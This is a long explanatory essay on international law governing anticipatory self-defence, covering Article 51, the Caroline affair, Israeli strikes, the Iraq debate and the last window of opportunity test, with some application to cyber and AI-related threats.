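# Imminence and anticipatory self-defence against cyber and AI threats

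## The ban on force and self-defence before an attack

Anticipatory self-defence is force that a state uses against an armed attack that is imminent but has not begun. International law bans force between states except in self-defence. Since the UN Charter took effect in 1945, lawyers have disagreed about whether that exception applies before an attack begins. Those who think it does need a test for how near and how certain an attack must be to count as imminent. Three tests dominate the debate. The Caroline standard goes back to a British raid on an American steamboat in 1837. The "last window of opportunity" test depends on whether waiting would deprive the defender of its last chance to defend itself effectively. The Bethlehem principles are a set of factors that Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, published in 2012.

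Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 revived the dispute over whether a state may use force in self-defence before it is attacked. The dispute now extends to cyber and AI threats. A cyberattack may do its damage minutes after the first visible sign, and some writers now ask whether a state could lawfully strike a data centre abroad because of what an AI system running there is about to do. The rules that would decide such a case date from the end of the Second World War, and no court has settled how they apply to a state that strikes first.

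### The ban and the exception

The *jus ad bellum* governs the decision to resort to force and is separate from the law on how to fight once a war is under way. Its central rule is Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, which requires member states to refrain from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. The ban binds only states. Schmitt and Pakkam (2024) explain in *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* that it covers conduct the law attributes to a state, usually because the state's own organs acted or because a private group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. A criminal gang that blows up a foreign power station, acting on its own, breaks other laws but does not violate Article 2(4).

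The Security Council, a body of fifteen states, is responsible for dealing with threats. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it decides whether a "threat to the peace" exists. It can then impose sanctions or, if those would not be enough, take military action, without waiting for an attack. But a decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can block it.

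Self-defence is the exception to the ban on force that a state can use without asking the Security Council first. Under Article 51 of the United Nations Charter, a state keeps its "inherent right" to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has done what is necessary to maintain peace. When other states come to the victim's aid, lawyers call it collective self-defence. A state that uses the right must report to the Council at once.

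The same rules also exist in customary law, which develops from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires or permits it. Both sides of the dispute over anticipatory self-defence rely on the rules existing in both treaty and custom. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, explained how the two relate in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States for arming the contra rebels, mining Nicaraguan ports and attacking oil installations. The United States claimed collective self-defence on behalf of El Salvador, whose rebels it accused Nicaragua of supplying. An American reservation prevented the judges from applying the Charter directly, so they decided the case under customary law. They held that customary law continues to exist alongside the Charter, because Article 51 makes sense only if a right of self-defence already existed,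 and the Charter leaves much of that right undefined, including what counts as an "armed attack".

### When force amounts to an armed attack

States must refrain from any "use of force", but they may defend themselves against an "armed attack". The ICJ read this difference in wording as a difference in gravity, so that only "the most grave forms of the use of force" are armed attacks. It measured gravity by "scale and effects", in a passage about armed bands that one state sends into another. A raid by such a band is an armed attack if its scale and effects would have made it more than a mere frontier incident had regular troops carried it out. The court held that supplying weapons or logistics to rebels is not an armed attack, although it may be an unlawful use of force or an unlawful intervention.

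This leaves a gap, because a state that suffers force below the threshold has been wronged but cannot use force in self-defence. It can complain to the Security Council or take countermeasures, which are peaceful steps that would be unlawful if they were not a response to an earlier wrong. The United States does not accept this gap. Roscini (2026), in *Assessing the Role of AI in Determining the Necessity and Proportionality*, points to the Pentagon's law of war manual, which treats "use of force" and "armed attack" as equivalent, so that any unlawful force gives rise to a right of self-defence.

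Which uses of force count as an armed attack is partly a matter of judgment. *Anticipatory Self-Defense in the Cyber Context* (Gill and Ducheine, 2013) describes an armed attack as force from outside a state's territory that goes beyond a small, isolated incident or ordinary crime. Several small attacks can together count as one armed attack if the same attacker carries them out against the same target and they are related in time and place. It is disputed whether a group that isn't acting for a state can commit an armed attack. Gill and Ducheine think it can, citing the Security Council's reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, but they concede that later ICJ decisions cast doubt on this.

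Before an attack begins, a defender who acts first has to predict whether its scale and effects would meet the threshold, as well as when it would happen. If the operation would have been only a nuisance or an act of espionage, its imminence does not justify force in self-defence.

### Necessity, proportionality and timing

An armed attack gives a state the right to defend itself, but two further conditions limit what it may do in response. Both come from customary law rather than the text of Article 51, and no one seriously disputes them.

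Necessity requires that no reasonable alternative to force would stop the attack. The defender does not have to try negotiation, sanctions or police work first. On Roscini's account, it is enough that the defender could reasonably expect them to fail. Once an attack is under way, the law all but presumes that talking would not help. Before an attack there is no such presumption, and the defender has to show why a warning, a request to the other government or a better defence at home would not have been enough.

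Most scholars, including Roscini, measure proportionality against the purpose of the response, so a state may use only the force needed to stop the attack. Gill and Ducheine give the example of a warship under fire from a missile battery on shore, which may ward off the missile and knock out the battery, while a state facing a full invasion may fight a war to defeat the invader. There is also some authority for weighing the response against the attack itself. In *Oil Platforms* (2003), the ICJ thought it disproportionate to destroy two Iranian frigates and several other craft in response to a mine that had damaged one American warship and killed nobody.

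*Imminence* and *immediacy* are often confused. Imminence limits how early a state may act against an attack that has not started, while immediacy limits how late it may respond to one that has already happened. The American measures against Nicaragua failed on immediacy, among other grounds, because they began several months after El Salvador's government had beaten back the rebels' main offensive. Force that comes too late looks like punishment, and armed reprisals are unlawful. The limit is flexible, though. Gill and Ducheine observe that a victim may need weeks to move its forces, consult allies or find out who attacked it, and that it does not lose its right to self-defence in the meantime.

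A common situation falls between these two, in which the attacker has struck and means to strike again. Roscini reports general agreement that the victim may use force to prevent another attack. A government can defend this position fairly easily, because it can cite an armed attack that has undeniably occurred while acting to prevent the next one. Many claims that sound anticipatory rely on an earlier attack in this way. Force is harder to justify when there has been no earlier attack.

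### Must the attack have begun?

On the restrictive view, Article 51 allows self-defence only once an armed attack has begun. On a rival view, a state may also act to avert an imminent attack. Wilmshurst (2005) discussed both in a set of principles for Chatham House, the London policy institute, and judged the second "widely, though not universally, accepted".

The restrictive case starts from the words "if an armed attack occurs" in Article 51. On an ordinary reading, they state a condition that an attack expected tomorrow has not met. The drafters mentioned threats in Article 2(4), which bans the "threat" of force as well as its use, and in Article 39, which empowers the Council to act on a "threat to the peace", but in Article 51 they wrote only "armed attack". On the restrictive reading, the three articles together mean that a state may act on its own only in response to an attack and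 must leave threats to the Council.

Gill and Ducheine reply that the wording does not settle the question, because it leaves open what an armed attack is and when one "occurs". Anticipatory self-defence is ruled out if an attack occurs only when a missile crosses the frontier, but an attack may begin well before that. They have a point, and some who hold the restrictive view partly agree. The Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein called a response to an attack that has started but not yet done harm "interceptive" self-defence, which would allow a state to act before a launched missile lands. The period before the launch, when the attacker has decided and prepared but not yet moved, remains in dispute. Gill and Ducheine extend "occurs" to that period as well, including clear preparations and even a proven intention to attack soon, which stretches the word considerably.

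The Charter's purpose also weighs against allowing self-defence before an attack. Its preamble opens with the resolve to save later generations from "the scourge of war" and includes the principle that states should not use armed force "save in the common interest". An exception that each government applies for itself is hard to reconcile with that purpose, because a government that is wrong about the threat starts the war it meant to prevent. Other states cannot see the intelligence behind such a decision, whereas an attack that has begun is a public fact.

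The best argument on the other side also rests on purpose. Self-defence exists to protect the victim, and a rule that makes a state absorb the first blow favours the aggressor. Gill and Ducheine call the resulting position untenable. The drafters may have expected the Council to intervene before an attack, but a single veto can prevent that. Waiting is a disadvantage even for a state that can survive a first strike and respond, and a state that cannot survive one risks destruction. Purpose can therefore support either side, and the argument for acting first becomes more persuasive as the expected attack becomes faster and more destructive.

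Defenders of anticipatory self-defence also argue from the text of Article 51, which calls self-defence an "inherent" right. Their argument has two premises, one sounder than the other: that Article 51 preserves a right states already had, and that this earlier right covered imminent attacks.

After the ICJ's 1986 judgment, it is hard to deny that the right of self-defence is older than the Charter. But the ICJ added that the Charter has "confirmed and influenced" the right's present content, and that custom has continued to develop under the Charter's influence since 1945. The content of the inherent right may therefore have changed. A lawyer also cannot rely on the Charter sentence that preserves the right without accounting for the words "if an armed attack occurs" in the same sentence.

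The historical claim that the older right covered imminent attacks rests mainly on the 1837 incident and the letters that followed. Critics object that states of that period were free to go to war, so their excuses for using force prove little. Gill and Ducheine answer that force short of war needed a legal justification even then. They also rely on the postwar trials at Nuremberg and Tokyo. At Nuremberg, German defendants claimed that the invasion of Norway in April 1940 had forestalled an Allied landing. The tribunal rejected the plea because the evidence pointed to other motives and because the Germans had not known of the Allied plans when they invaded. The Tokyo case concerned the Dutch declaration of war on Japan, made straight after Pearl Harbor and about a month before Japanese forces moved against the Dutch East Indies. The judges held that the declaration gave Japan no right of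 self-defence, since Japan plainly meant to take the colony as soon as it could.

These precedents are of limited help, because neither involved a lawful first strike on a state still at peace with its neighbours. The Nuremberg judges assumed that a state might forestall an attack, but found that Germany had not been doing so. The Netherlands declared war on Japan when Japan was already attacking across the Pacific, and could equally have been joining the defence of Britain and the United States.

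The drafting history does not settle whether Article 51 narrowed the older right of self-defence. Negotiators added the article late because Latin American states wanted to protect their mutual-defence arrangements. Gill and Ducheine infer that nobody meant to narrow the older right. Martynova (2025) notes in *Article 51 and cyberspace* that the committee apparently never debated what an "armed attack" was. This silence could mean that the drafters left the older right alone, or that they thought the new condition too obvious to need discussion.

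The dispute then depends largely on who bears the burden of proof. Gill and Ducheine place it on those who say that the law changed in 1945, and they stress that no international court has ever ruled out anticipatory self-defence as a matter of law, nor has the Security Council or the General Assembly. Lawyers who read the right of self-defence narrowly would reply that the Charter itself changed the law, and that whoever claims an exception to a ban must establish it. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression does not settle the question, because it treats the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter as *prima facie* evidence of aggression but lets the Security Council conclude otherwise in the circumstances.

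### Two Israeli strikes

The argument concerns both anticipatory self-defence, which responds to an imminent attack, and preventive force, which responds to a danger that may develop later. The terms have never been stable, and British ministers and American strategists have used "pre-emptive" for both. The usual illustrations are two Israeli operations fourteen years apart.

On the morning of 5 June 1967 Israeli aircraft destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground. Over the previous three weeks Egypt had moved its army into Sinai, told the UN peacekeepers there to leave, and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli shipping. Israel told the Security Council that Egyptian forces had moved first and that closing the straits was itself an act of aggression, so it was arguing that the attack on it had already begun. Many textbooks nevertheless present the strike as the model of anticipatory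 self-defence, with an enemy massed at the border, war expected within days, and a defender too small to take the first hit. Soviet attempts to have the UN condemn Israel failed, which shows that enough states found the strike tolerable but not that they agreed on why. Historians still argue about whether Egypt would have attacked at all.

On 7 June 1981, Israel bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started up. Israel said that the reactor would give Iraq nuclear weapons, and that bombing it after start-up would spread radioactive material over the city. This argument, that Israel had to act before it lost the chance, persuaded no member of the Security Council. The Council unanimously adopted Resolution 487, with the United States voting in favour, which strongly condemned the strike as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, had joined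 the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had accepted international inspections. Any Iraqi nuclear attack would have been years away.

Israel's evidence in 1967 suggested that an attack was days away. When it bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the danger was a capability that Iraq might one day decide to use. The Security Council's vote on Osirak is about as firm a rejection of preventive force as UN practice contains. It is less useful as a guide to the law on imminent attacks, because some delegations objected that Iraq had not attacked and others that no attack was near, and the resolution did not choose between these objections.

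### Iraq and the reform debate

In September 2002, the Bush administration revived the doctrine of preventive force with a national security strategy that claimed a right to act against threats before they had fully formed. Other governments had to state their positions. Baroness Symons gave Britain's in Hansard's *HL Deb 04 November 2002 vol 640 cc52-3WA* (2002). She supported using force "pre-emptively where an attack is imminent", and added that this applied to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction as much as to older dangers. The Attorney General, Lord Goldsmith, was blunter in his confidential advice on Iraq. In a passage The Independent later printed, he noted that Washington was arguing for a broad right to pre-empt future danger, and wrote that "there must be some degree of imminence".

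Goldsmith set out the British position publicly in a House of Lords debate (*HL Deb 21 April 2004 vol 660 cc356-76*, 2004). He argued that Article 51 recognised an existing right of self-defence without changing its scope, and that this right included force against an imminent attack. He said it did not authorise "a pre-emptive strike against a threat that is more remote". Force also had to be a last resort and proportionate to the threat. He denied that Britain had relied on any theory of pre-emption to invade Iraq; the government's case rested on Security Council resolutions.

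The speech is an orthodox defence of imminence, and it relies on the "inherent right" argument with all its weaknesses. But Goldsmith went further in one passage, saying that what counts as imminent "will develop to meet new circumstances and new threats". He said a state may act on evidence of further imminent terrorist attacks even without specific evidence of where they will take place or what form they will take. In the same speech, he therefore ruled out force against remote threats and loosened the imminence requirement that was supposed to exclude them. Bethlehem later quoted the statement in the article that contains his principles.

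The American claim alarmed people at the UN. Gareth Evans, a former Australian foreign minister, objected in *When is it right to fight?* that it stretched self-defence to threats neither actual nor imminent and left the state using force as the only judge of whether a threat existed. Kofi Annan, then Secretary-General, appointed a High-level Panel that included Evans. In its December 2004 report, the panel accepted self-defence against an imminent attack, which Gill and Ducheine count as important support for their position. But the panel said a state with good evidence of a more distant danger should take it to the Security Council, because allowing one state to act alone would mean allowing all states to do so. Annan agreed in his March 2005 report, *In Larger Freedom*, that Article 51 covers imminent threats and that the Council should deal with latent ones.

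Many governments rejected the view that Article 51 allows self-defence before an attack. The Non-Aligned Movement, a grouping of well over a hundred states, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America, answered that the article is restrictive and that nobody should rewrite or reinterpret it. The world summit of September 2005 avoided the disagreement. Leaders declared the Charter sufficient to address the full range of threats to peace, which both sides could accept because they interpreted the Charter differently.

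The ICJ has twice declined to decide whether a state may lawfully respond to an imminent attack. In 1986 neither party had raised the question, and the judges "expresse[d] no view on that issue". The question came up again in December 2005, in the ICJ's *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005), after Ugandan troops had occupied large parts of eastern Congo. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), Uganda's pleadings described Congo and Sudan preparing to attack Ugandan forces and called this a "grave threat". Yet Uganda insisted that its operation, code-named Safe Haven, was not a response to an anticipated attack, and the judges again declined to rule on the point.

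The ICJ did examine the order behind the operation. The Ugandan high command had listed five objectives, including denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and guarding against "irresponsible threats of invasion". Only one of the five referred to anything that had already happened. The court found these aims "essentially preventative" and inconsistent with self-defence. It added that seizing airports and towns hundreds of kilometres from the border seemed neither necessary nor proportionate as a response to cross-border raids. It held that Article 51 allows force only within strict limits, that it does not allow force to protect perceived security interests beyond those limits, and that a worried state can turn to the Security Council.

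Lawyers who read the right of self-defence narrowly often quote that last passage. On the facts, the court was rejecting preventive force, and Uganda's was an easy case. The court had just declined, for the second time, to discuss imminent attacks, so it can hardly have decided the question a few paragraphs later. Still, if the judges had thought anticipatory self-defence plainly lawful, they would probably have chosen milder words.

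### Where states stand

The United Kingdom accepts self-defence against an imminent attack but rejects preventive force. The United States claimed a right to respond to any "actual or imminent armed attack" in its 2021 submission to the UN on cyber operations, which Martynova quotes. At times it has claimed a broader right. Israel has acted on a broader view than either state.

Germany's position is harder to classify. Martynova reports that Germany requires an attack to be imminent, which suggests that it accepts anticipatory self-defence. But Germany also denies in its paper that a state may strike "a prospective attacker who has not yet initiated an attack". Taken literally, that would allow little beyond interceptive self-defence. Brazil has told the UN that "preventive self-defence" has no basis in Article 51 or in custom. Because usage of that term varies so much, we cannot tell from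 the statement alone whether Brazil would also condemn a strike made hours before an invasion.

The Non-Aligned Movement's 2005 statement remains the most widely supported expression of the restrictive view. The number of states behind a position matters in forming customary law, so the statement is a serious obstacle to any claim that the law has settled in favour of anticipatory self-defence. It is weaker evidence of what each member would say if its own cities were the target, because a joint text hides differences between members and many signatories have published no detailed position.

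Scholars are similarly divided. In 2013, Gill and Ducheine saw widespread support for acting against a manifest threat of attack. Roscini, writing in 2026, says the place of anticipatory self-defence in customary law is still debated. If it is lawful at all, he would confine it to attacks that are unavoidable and so close that there is "genuinely no time" to pursue alternatives. He finds no basis for preventive force in the text of Article 51 or in state practice.

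No outside authority is likely to end the disagreement soon. Schmitt and Pakkam point out that only states can interpret these rules with binding effect, through consensus over time. They add that until states reach one, each has some latitude, provided it reads the Charter in good faith. A government that wants to act early gains little by defending preventive force, because hardly any other state will accept it as lawful, so it does better to call the threat imminent and argue about what "imminent" means.

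## The Caroline standard

Arguments about what "imminent" means usually start from a sentence that US Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote in April 1841, protesting a British raid on American soil more than three years earlier. Lawyers call the sentence the Caroline standard, after the steamboat the raiders destroyed, and many treat it as the customary law on when a state may defend itself before an attack.

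### The raid and the McLeod affair

In December 1837 a rebellion against British rule broke out in Upper Canada, now southern Ontario, and collapsed within days. Its leader, William Lyon Mackenzie, escaped to Buffalo, New York, and recruited American sympathisers. Occelli (2003), in *"Sinking" the Caroline*, reports that he promised each 300 acres and 100 silver dollars. In mid-December his force occupied Navy Island, on the Canadian side of the Niagara River, and began firing cannon at the Canadian shore. The United States was officially neutral but failed to stop men and weapons crossing from New York.

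On 29 December the *Caroline*, a small, privately owned American steamer, began ferrying recruits and supplies to Navy Island. Colonel Allan MacNab, who commanded the militia on the Canadian shore, saw it and asked his naval commander, Andrew Drew, "do you think you can cut that vessel out?", meaning seize it at anchor in a covert raid. Forcese quotes the exchange from Drew's memoirs in *The Raid*, a chapter of his *Destroying the Caroline* (2018). Drew expected to find the steamer at the island, but it had tied up for the night at Schlosser, on the New York bank. His men boarded it there around midnight, set it on fire and let the current take it. Watt (1931), in *The case of Alexander McLeod*, found that it sank a mile or two above Niagara Falls, contrary to popular accounts that it went over with people on board. He also found that the evidence proved only one death, that of an American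 named Amos Durfee.

The United States demanded redress in 1838, and Britain put off answering. The dispute escalated in November 1840, when New York arrested Alexander McLeod, a Canadian deputy sheriff, and charged him with murder and arson over the raid. According to Watt, he had been five or six miles away that night. Lord Palmerston, the British foreign secretary, instructed Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, to leave the city if New York executed McLeod. Fox argued that the raid was a public act of the British authorities, so no individual could be held responsible for it in court. Webster accepted this, but it meant that Britain had to justify the raid, and his letter to Fox of 24 April 1841 set out what Britain would have to prove. A New York jury later acquitted McLeod.

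### Webster's letter and Ashburton's reply

In the correspondence, printed in his *Diplomatic and Official Papers* (1848), Webster granted that nations have a right of self-defence, but held that only "a clear and absolute necessity" could justify using it for hostile acts inside a country at peace. Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that its men, even if the emergency allowed them to cross the border, had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". Neither demand contains the word "imminent", though the American minister in London had used it in 1838.

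In 1842 Britain sent Lord Ashburton to Washington to settle several disputes, and on 27 July Webster gave him an extract from the letter. Ashburton replied the next day that the two governments were "perfectly agreed as to the general principles" of law. He wrote that every state had to respect its neighbour's territory, but that an overpowering necessity could suspend that duty for the shortest possible time.

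Ashburton then argued that Britain had met Webster's test. The rebels had twelve guns on the island and were firing on people across the water. Protests had achieved nothing, and an American militia regiment stationed nearby had looked on without interfering. Ashburton asked how long a man must wait for the authorities when someone standing on ground he has no right to enter is striking him with a long weapon. He also defended the way the raid was carried out, saying that Drew's men had gone at night to limit the loss of life and had burned the ship because the current was too strong for them to take it away. But he regretted that Britain had not explained itself and apologised at once. On 6 August Webster answered that they differed only over whether the facts fitted the test, and he dropped the complaint.

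The two men therefore agreed on a test but not on whether the raid passed it, and historians still disagree. Occelli reports the doubts of Kenneth Stevens, who pointed out that the British had 2,500 men available to repel an attack and had watched the steamer for hours. In another chapter, *The Merits of the Case*, Forcese finds little fault with the raid under Webster's test, because the American authorities seemed unable to suppress the rebels. He concedes, though, that the Canadians could have waited for the steamer's next trip into Canadian waters, where an attack would have raised no question of foreign territory. This concession is awkward for his view, because a defender who can wait for the next crossing does seem to have a choice of means.

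### What the formula requires

Two of Webster's phrases concern time. "Instant" means that the need for force must exist now, not merely be expected later. "No moment for deliberation" means that the defender has no time left to do anything except act. Webster gave some idea of the timescale he had in mind when he required Britain to prove that "daylight could not be waited for", which meant that its case failed if it could safely have waited until morning.

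"Leaving no choice of means" concerns alternatives and corresponds to what lawyers now call necessity. Webster said Britain had to show that a warning to the people on board was impracticable or would have been useless, and that seizing and holding the ship would not have been enough. Lack of time can remove alternatives, which is perhaps why the phrases are easy to confuse, but they are separate requirements and either can be met without the other. A government that has a week before an invasion, for example, may still have no alternative to force.

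"Overwhelming" seems to refer to the seriousness of the danger, which had to be great enough to override another state's right to its territory. The word doesn't fit neatly under either heading, though Forcese groups it with "no choice of means" under necessity. A modern lawyer might also connect it with the gravity of an armed attack, but Webster wrote long before that threshold existed.

Webster's demand that Britain do nothing "unreasonable or excessive" is an early statement of proportionality. He wrote that necessity both justifies the act and limits it. He complained that the raiders had attacked in the dark, while unarmed men were asleep on board, without trying to separate the innocent from the guilty. The proportionality requirement applies only after a state has shown a necessity to act, so a restrained operation can still be unlawful because it came too early.

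Webster also put the whole burden of proof on the state that had used force, so Britain had to show that it had been necessary.

### Was the raid anticipatory?

The raid fits poorly as a case of anticipatory self-defence, though much of the modern debate treats it as one. By 29 December the rebels had held Canadian territory for nearly two weeks and had shelled the mainland and boats on the river. Forcese describes the raid as an effort to weaken "a weeks-old attack", and calls its later use in debates about anticipatory self-defence "astonishing". Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, quotes both remarks, agrees, and admits to having made the mistake himself. Part of the confusion arises because some writers have placed Navy Island in the United States, which makes the rebels appear to have been preparing an invasion when they had already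 begun one.

Ashburton's letter supports Forcese. In Ashburton's examples, a man with a long weapon is already striking, and cannon are already destroying life and property. He did not argue that Britain could act before an attack began.

Green (2019), in a *Book Review* of Forcese's history, offers the partial answer that the steamer had docked for the night, so one attack had arguably ended and the next had not begun. He finds this less convincing after reading Forcese than he did before, and it does look strained, because the guns and men were still on the island and the steamer was reinforcing them. At most, the raid belongs with the less controversial cases in which an attacker has struck and intends to strike again.

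Green's other answer is stronger. Whatever happened in 1837, lawyers have long used the formula as a test of imminence. If that usage has become law, the facts of the raid no longer matter much. But a government that makes this argument cannot cite the raid as an example of a state lawfully striking first, and has to rely on later practice instead.

The idea of acting before an attack is older than the *Caroline*. Kearley's *Raising the Caroline* (1999) cites the American jurist James Kent, who wrote in 1826 that a danger justifying war must be "great, distinct and imminent". Kent may have taken this idea from the Swiss writer Emer de Vattel, who allowed a nation to anticipate another's plots provided it did not act on vague suspicion. These passages are better evidence than the raid that nineteenth-century lawyers accepted some anticipatory force. But they concern just causes of war, and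 they date from a time when governments could lawfully go to war for many other reasons.

### From a border dispute to a general rule

The same objection applies to the letters, which predate the ban on force by a century. Britain needed an excuse only because it was at peace with the United States when it sent armed men across the border.

The vocabulary was also looser than it is now. Kearley shows that writers of the period used "self-defence", "self-preservation" and "necessity" almost interchangeably. The British government's lawyers spoke only of self-preservation. Derek Bowett, whose 1958 book on self-defence remains a standard work, thought that Britain had strictly acted out of necessity towards the United States, not self-defence, because it never based its case on an American breach of duty.

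Webster set a demanding test because, in his view, the United States had done nothing wrong. It had passed neutrality laws and prosecuted people who broke them, yet Britain had attacked a ship in its territory. The strict test protected an innocent third country, and it does not follow that a state about to launch an invasion deserves the same protection. One can argue that since the test was this strict when the letters were written and war was lawful, it should be no looser now that force is banned. That argument has some appeal, but it overlooks Webster's reason for being strict.

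Kearley bases his history of the formula on this difference. For about a century, American textbooks discussed the incident mainly under the rights of neutral states, and British ones under self-preservation, but both treated Webster's words as a rule about entering another country's territory. In 1938 the British lawyer Robert Jennings called the case the *locus classicus*, or standard authority, of the law of self-defence. He was writing about intervention in self-defence, but later writers repeated the phrase without that context. In 1963 Humphrey Waldock rewrote the chapter on force in a leading textbook and presented Webster's words as the conditions for all self-defence. Rosalyn Higgins, later president of the ICJ, did the same in a book that year. Kearley suspects that the Charter encouraged the change, because Webster's strict wording suited lawyers who wanted tight limits on force.

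He objects that the general version leads to absurd results. A country under invasion would have to show that it had no choice of means before it fired on troops inside its own borders. Kearley would therefore limit the formula to force used abroad, either against a threat from a country that has done no wrong or against a state about to attack. The formula would still cover anticipatory self-defence, although he says himself that those two situations differ. His narrower version fits one modern problem fairly well, because a private group preparing an attack from computers in a country whose government is not involved resembles Mackenzie's men in New York more than an army massing at a frontier. The language of today's "unwilling or unable" doctrine, under which a state may use force in a host state that will not or cannot stop a non-state attacker, also dates from the affair. Waxman quotes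 a British governor who wrote in 1838 that the American authorities were "either unable or unwilling" to prevent aggression against Canada.

Occelli goes further than Kearley and would drop the formula. She argues that the letters were a diplomatic compromise between two men anxious to avoid a war, and that Ashburton repeated Webster's words out of tact. She also observes that the United States itself had not followed the rule. In 1817 it sent forces into Spanish Florida, arguing that Spain could not control the territory, though it faced no emergency of the kind Webster later required Britain to show.

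The point about motive is weak, because governments often accept legal rules that suit them. Ashburton also went beyond repeating Webster's test and argued at length that Britain had met it. Webster's final letter stated the test in general terms, as a limit on every self-defence exception to the inviolability of territory. But Occelli is right that two governments cannot create a custom for the whole world, and neither can textbook writers.

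Her evidence of what states do is mixed. She cites the American raids on Libya in 1986 and on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998, which the United States defended without meeting Webster's time limits. Those raids followed attacks that had already happened, so they are little evidence of what a state must show before a first attack. By contrast, Ghana quoted the formula in the Security Council during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Green (2006), in *Docking the Caroline*, takes a middle position that seems about right, arguing that the formula is not itself today's customary law but remains useful for understanding it.

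### Can a state plan its defence?

Taken literally, "no moment for deliberation" would rule out almost any organised defence, including the attack Ashburton was justifying. MacNab had watched the steamer, chosen a commander and sent out boats after dark. Ashburton replied that the plan had been to take the ship in Canadian waters, and that Drew found it on the American side only when he rounded the island, so he decided on the spot to enter the United States. This explains why Drew had no time to consult anyone, but it does not explain why he could not have turned back.

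In 1894 the English jurist John Westlake thought Webster had stated the law correctly except for this phrase, which was unnecessary if deliberation could "only confirm the propriety of the act". Occelli adds that deliberation before using force is desirable. A government that takes a day to check its intelligence, consult its allies or approach the Security Council is behaving better than one that fires at once, yet under a literal reading the delay would weaken its claim of self-defence.

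A more sensible reading is that the phrase concerns the time left for alternatives to work. On this reading, a state may prepare for months and still satisfy Webster, as long as no peaceful course remains when it acts. Waxman, following Forcese, likewise thinks the formula can accommodate flexible standards and need not be a bright line. But with this flexibility the time limit loses much of its content. If a defender may plan, consult and choose its moment, the word "instant" no longer settles how early is too early. The last window of opportunity test is meant to answer that question.

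### A threat measured in minutes

A very fast threat has the opposite effect on the formula, because it almost automatically satisfies "no moment for deliberation", the element that caused Britain most trouble in 1837. Suppose a government receives a warning that an operation running on computers abroad will disable its power grid in ten minutes. Ten minutes is too short to try diplomacy, convene the Council or wait for daylight.

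A false alarm could also satisfy Webster's requirement of "no moment for deliberation", because it leaves the defender just as little time as a real attack. The shortage of time is therefore no evidence that an attack is coming. Webster had little reason to dwell on this, since nobody doubted that the rebels on Navy Island were real. Kent had addressed this fifteen years earlier, when he wrote that the danger must be "great, distinct and imminent" and must not rest on "vague and uncertain suspicion". The speed of an attack helps to show only that the danger is imminent. It may make it harder to show that the danger is distinct, because the defender has less time to check what it is seeing.

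Speed also does not show that there is no choice of means, because it rules out only the slow alternatives. The grid operator might disconnect the threatened systems or block the hostile traffic, and the company that owns the foreign machines might be able to switch them off. These are the modern counterparts of Webster's questions about warning the crew and detaining the ship, and some of them may take less time than a strike. The government may also have known about the danger for months. If so, it would have to explain why it had not used the time before the last ten minutes to deliberate and try other means.

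## The last window of opportunity

Under the last window of opportunity test, a state may use force against an armed attack that has not begun if the attacker is capable of carrying it out and clearly committed to doing so, and the defender will lose its last chance of effective defence unless it acts now. Unlike a purely temporal test, it depends on how long the defender can wait rather than how soon the attack will come, so it sets no limit on how far off the attack may be.

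The expected attack must still be grave enough to count as an armed attack, and the response must still be necessary and proportionate.

### From Schmitt to Brandis

The test is largely the work of the American legal scholar Michael Schmitt. O'Meara (2022), in *Reconceptualising the right of self-defence against 'imminent' armed attacks*, cites a 1992 article by Schmitt on state-sponsored assassination as an early source of it. Schmitt developed the test after the Bush administration published its 2002 security strategy. Schmitt (2003), in *Preemptive Strategies in International Law*, argued that it would be absurd to make a state "take the first hit" when it could defend itself by acting earlier. He thought force was lawful when the attack was almost certain, the aggressor had "irrevocably committed itself to attack", and the victim had to act immediately to defend itself meaningfully.

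Schmitt accepted that a narrow reading of the Caroline standard may have suited the nineteenth century. But he argued that modern weapons can inflict a devastating blow almost at once and that terrorists are hard to find. A state that has located a terrorist group may need to strike long before the group's planned attack, because it is unlikely to get another chance.

The idea then entered the Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia launched the project in 2009, and Schmitt was its general editor. Rule 73 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) provides that the right to use force in self-defence "arises if a cyber armed attack occurs ...", and adds a requirement of immediacy. It was Rule 15 in the original *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013). Schmitt and Pakkam note that the second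 group of experts did not change the substance of the first group's rules and commentary on self-defence.

Rule 73 does not define "imminent", so the last window test comes from the commentary. In a passage O'Meara quotes from the 2013 edition, the experts asked whether a state that failed to act now could reasonably expect to be unable to defend itself once the attack started. They considered this question critical, rather than how close in time the defensive action was to the attack, and accepted that the window might open long before the attack. The manual has no official standing, and its introduction presents it only as the opinions of the experts.

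Australia's government publicly adopted the test in April 2017, when Attorney-General Brandis (2017) gave a lecture at the University of Queensland titled *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack in International Law*. He said he was explaining an existing policy. Because the timing of an attack is often unknown, he argued, a government should look for "the last feasible window of opportunity to act". A state could use force when the attacker was "clearly committed to launching an armed attack" and the state would otherwise lose its last opportunity to defend itself effectively. Brandis cited the Tallinn Manual to show that his approach was uncontroversial. But Schmitt had proposed the test and then edited the manual, so the agreement between the three sources is weaker evidence than it looks.

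The wording also loosened from *irrevocably* committed, meaning the attacker will not turn back, to *clearly* committed, meaning it has made its intentions plain but might still change its mind. In a 2022 analysis of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, Schmitt required "a decision to launch an armed attack" and listed capability as a separate element, which he had not done in his 2003 summary. Kevin Jon Heller, a critic of the test, quotes the 2022 version in Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025). He points out that when Schmitt assessed Israel's 2025 strikes on Iran, he stretched capability to cover weapons an attacker would probably soon acquire.

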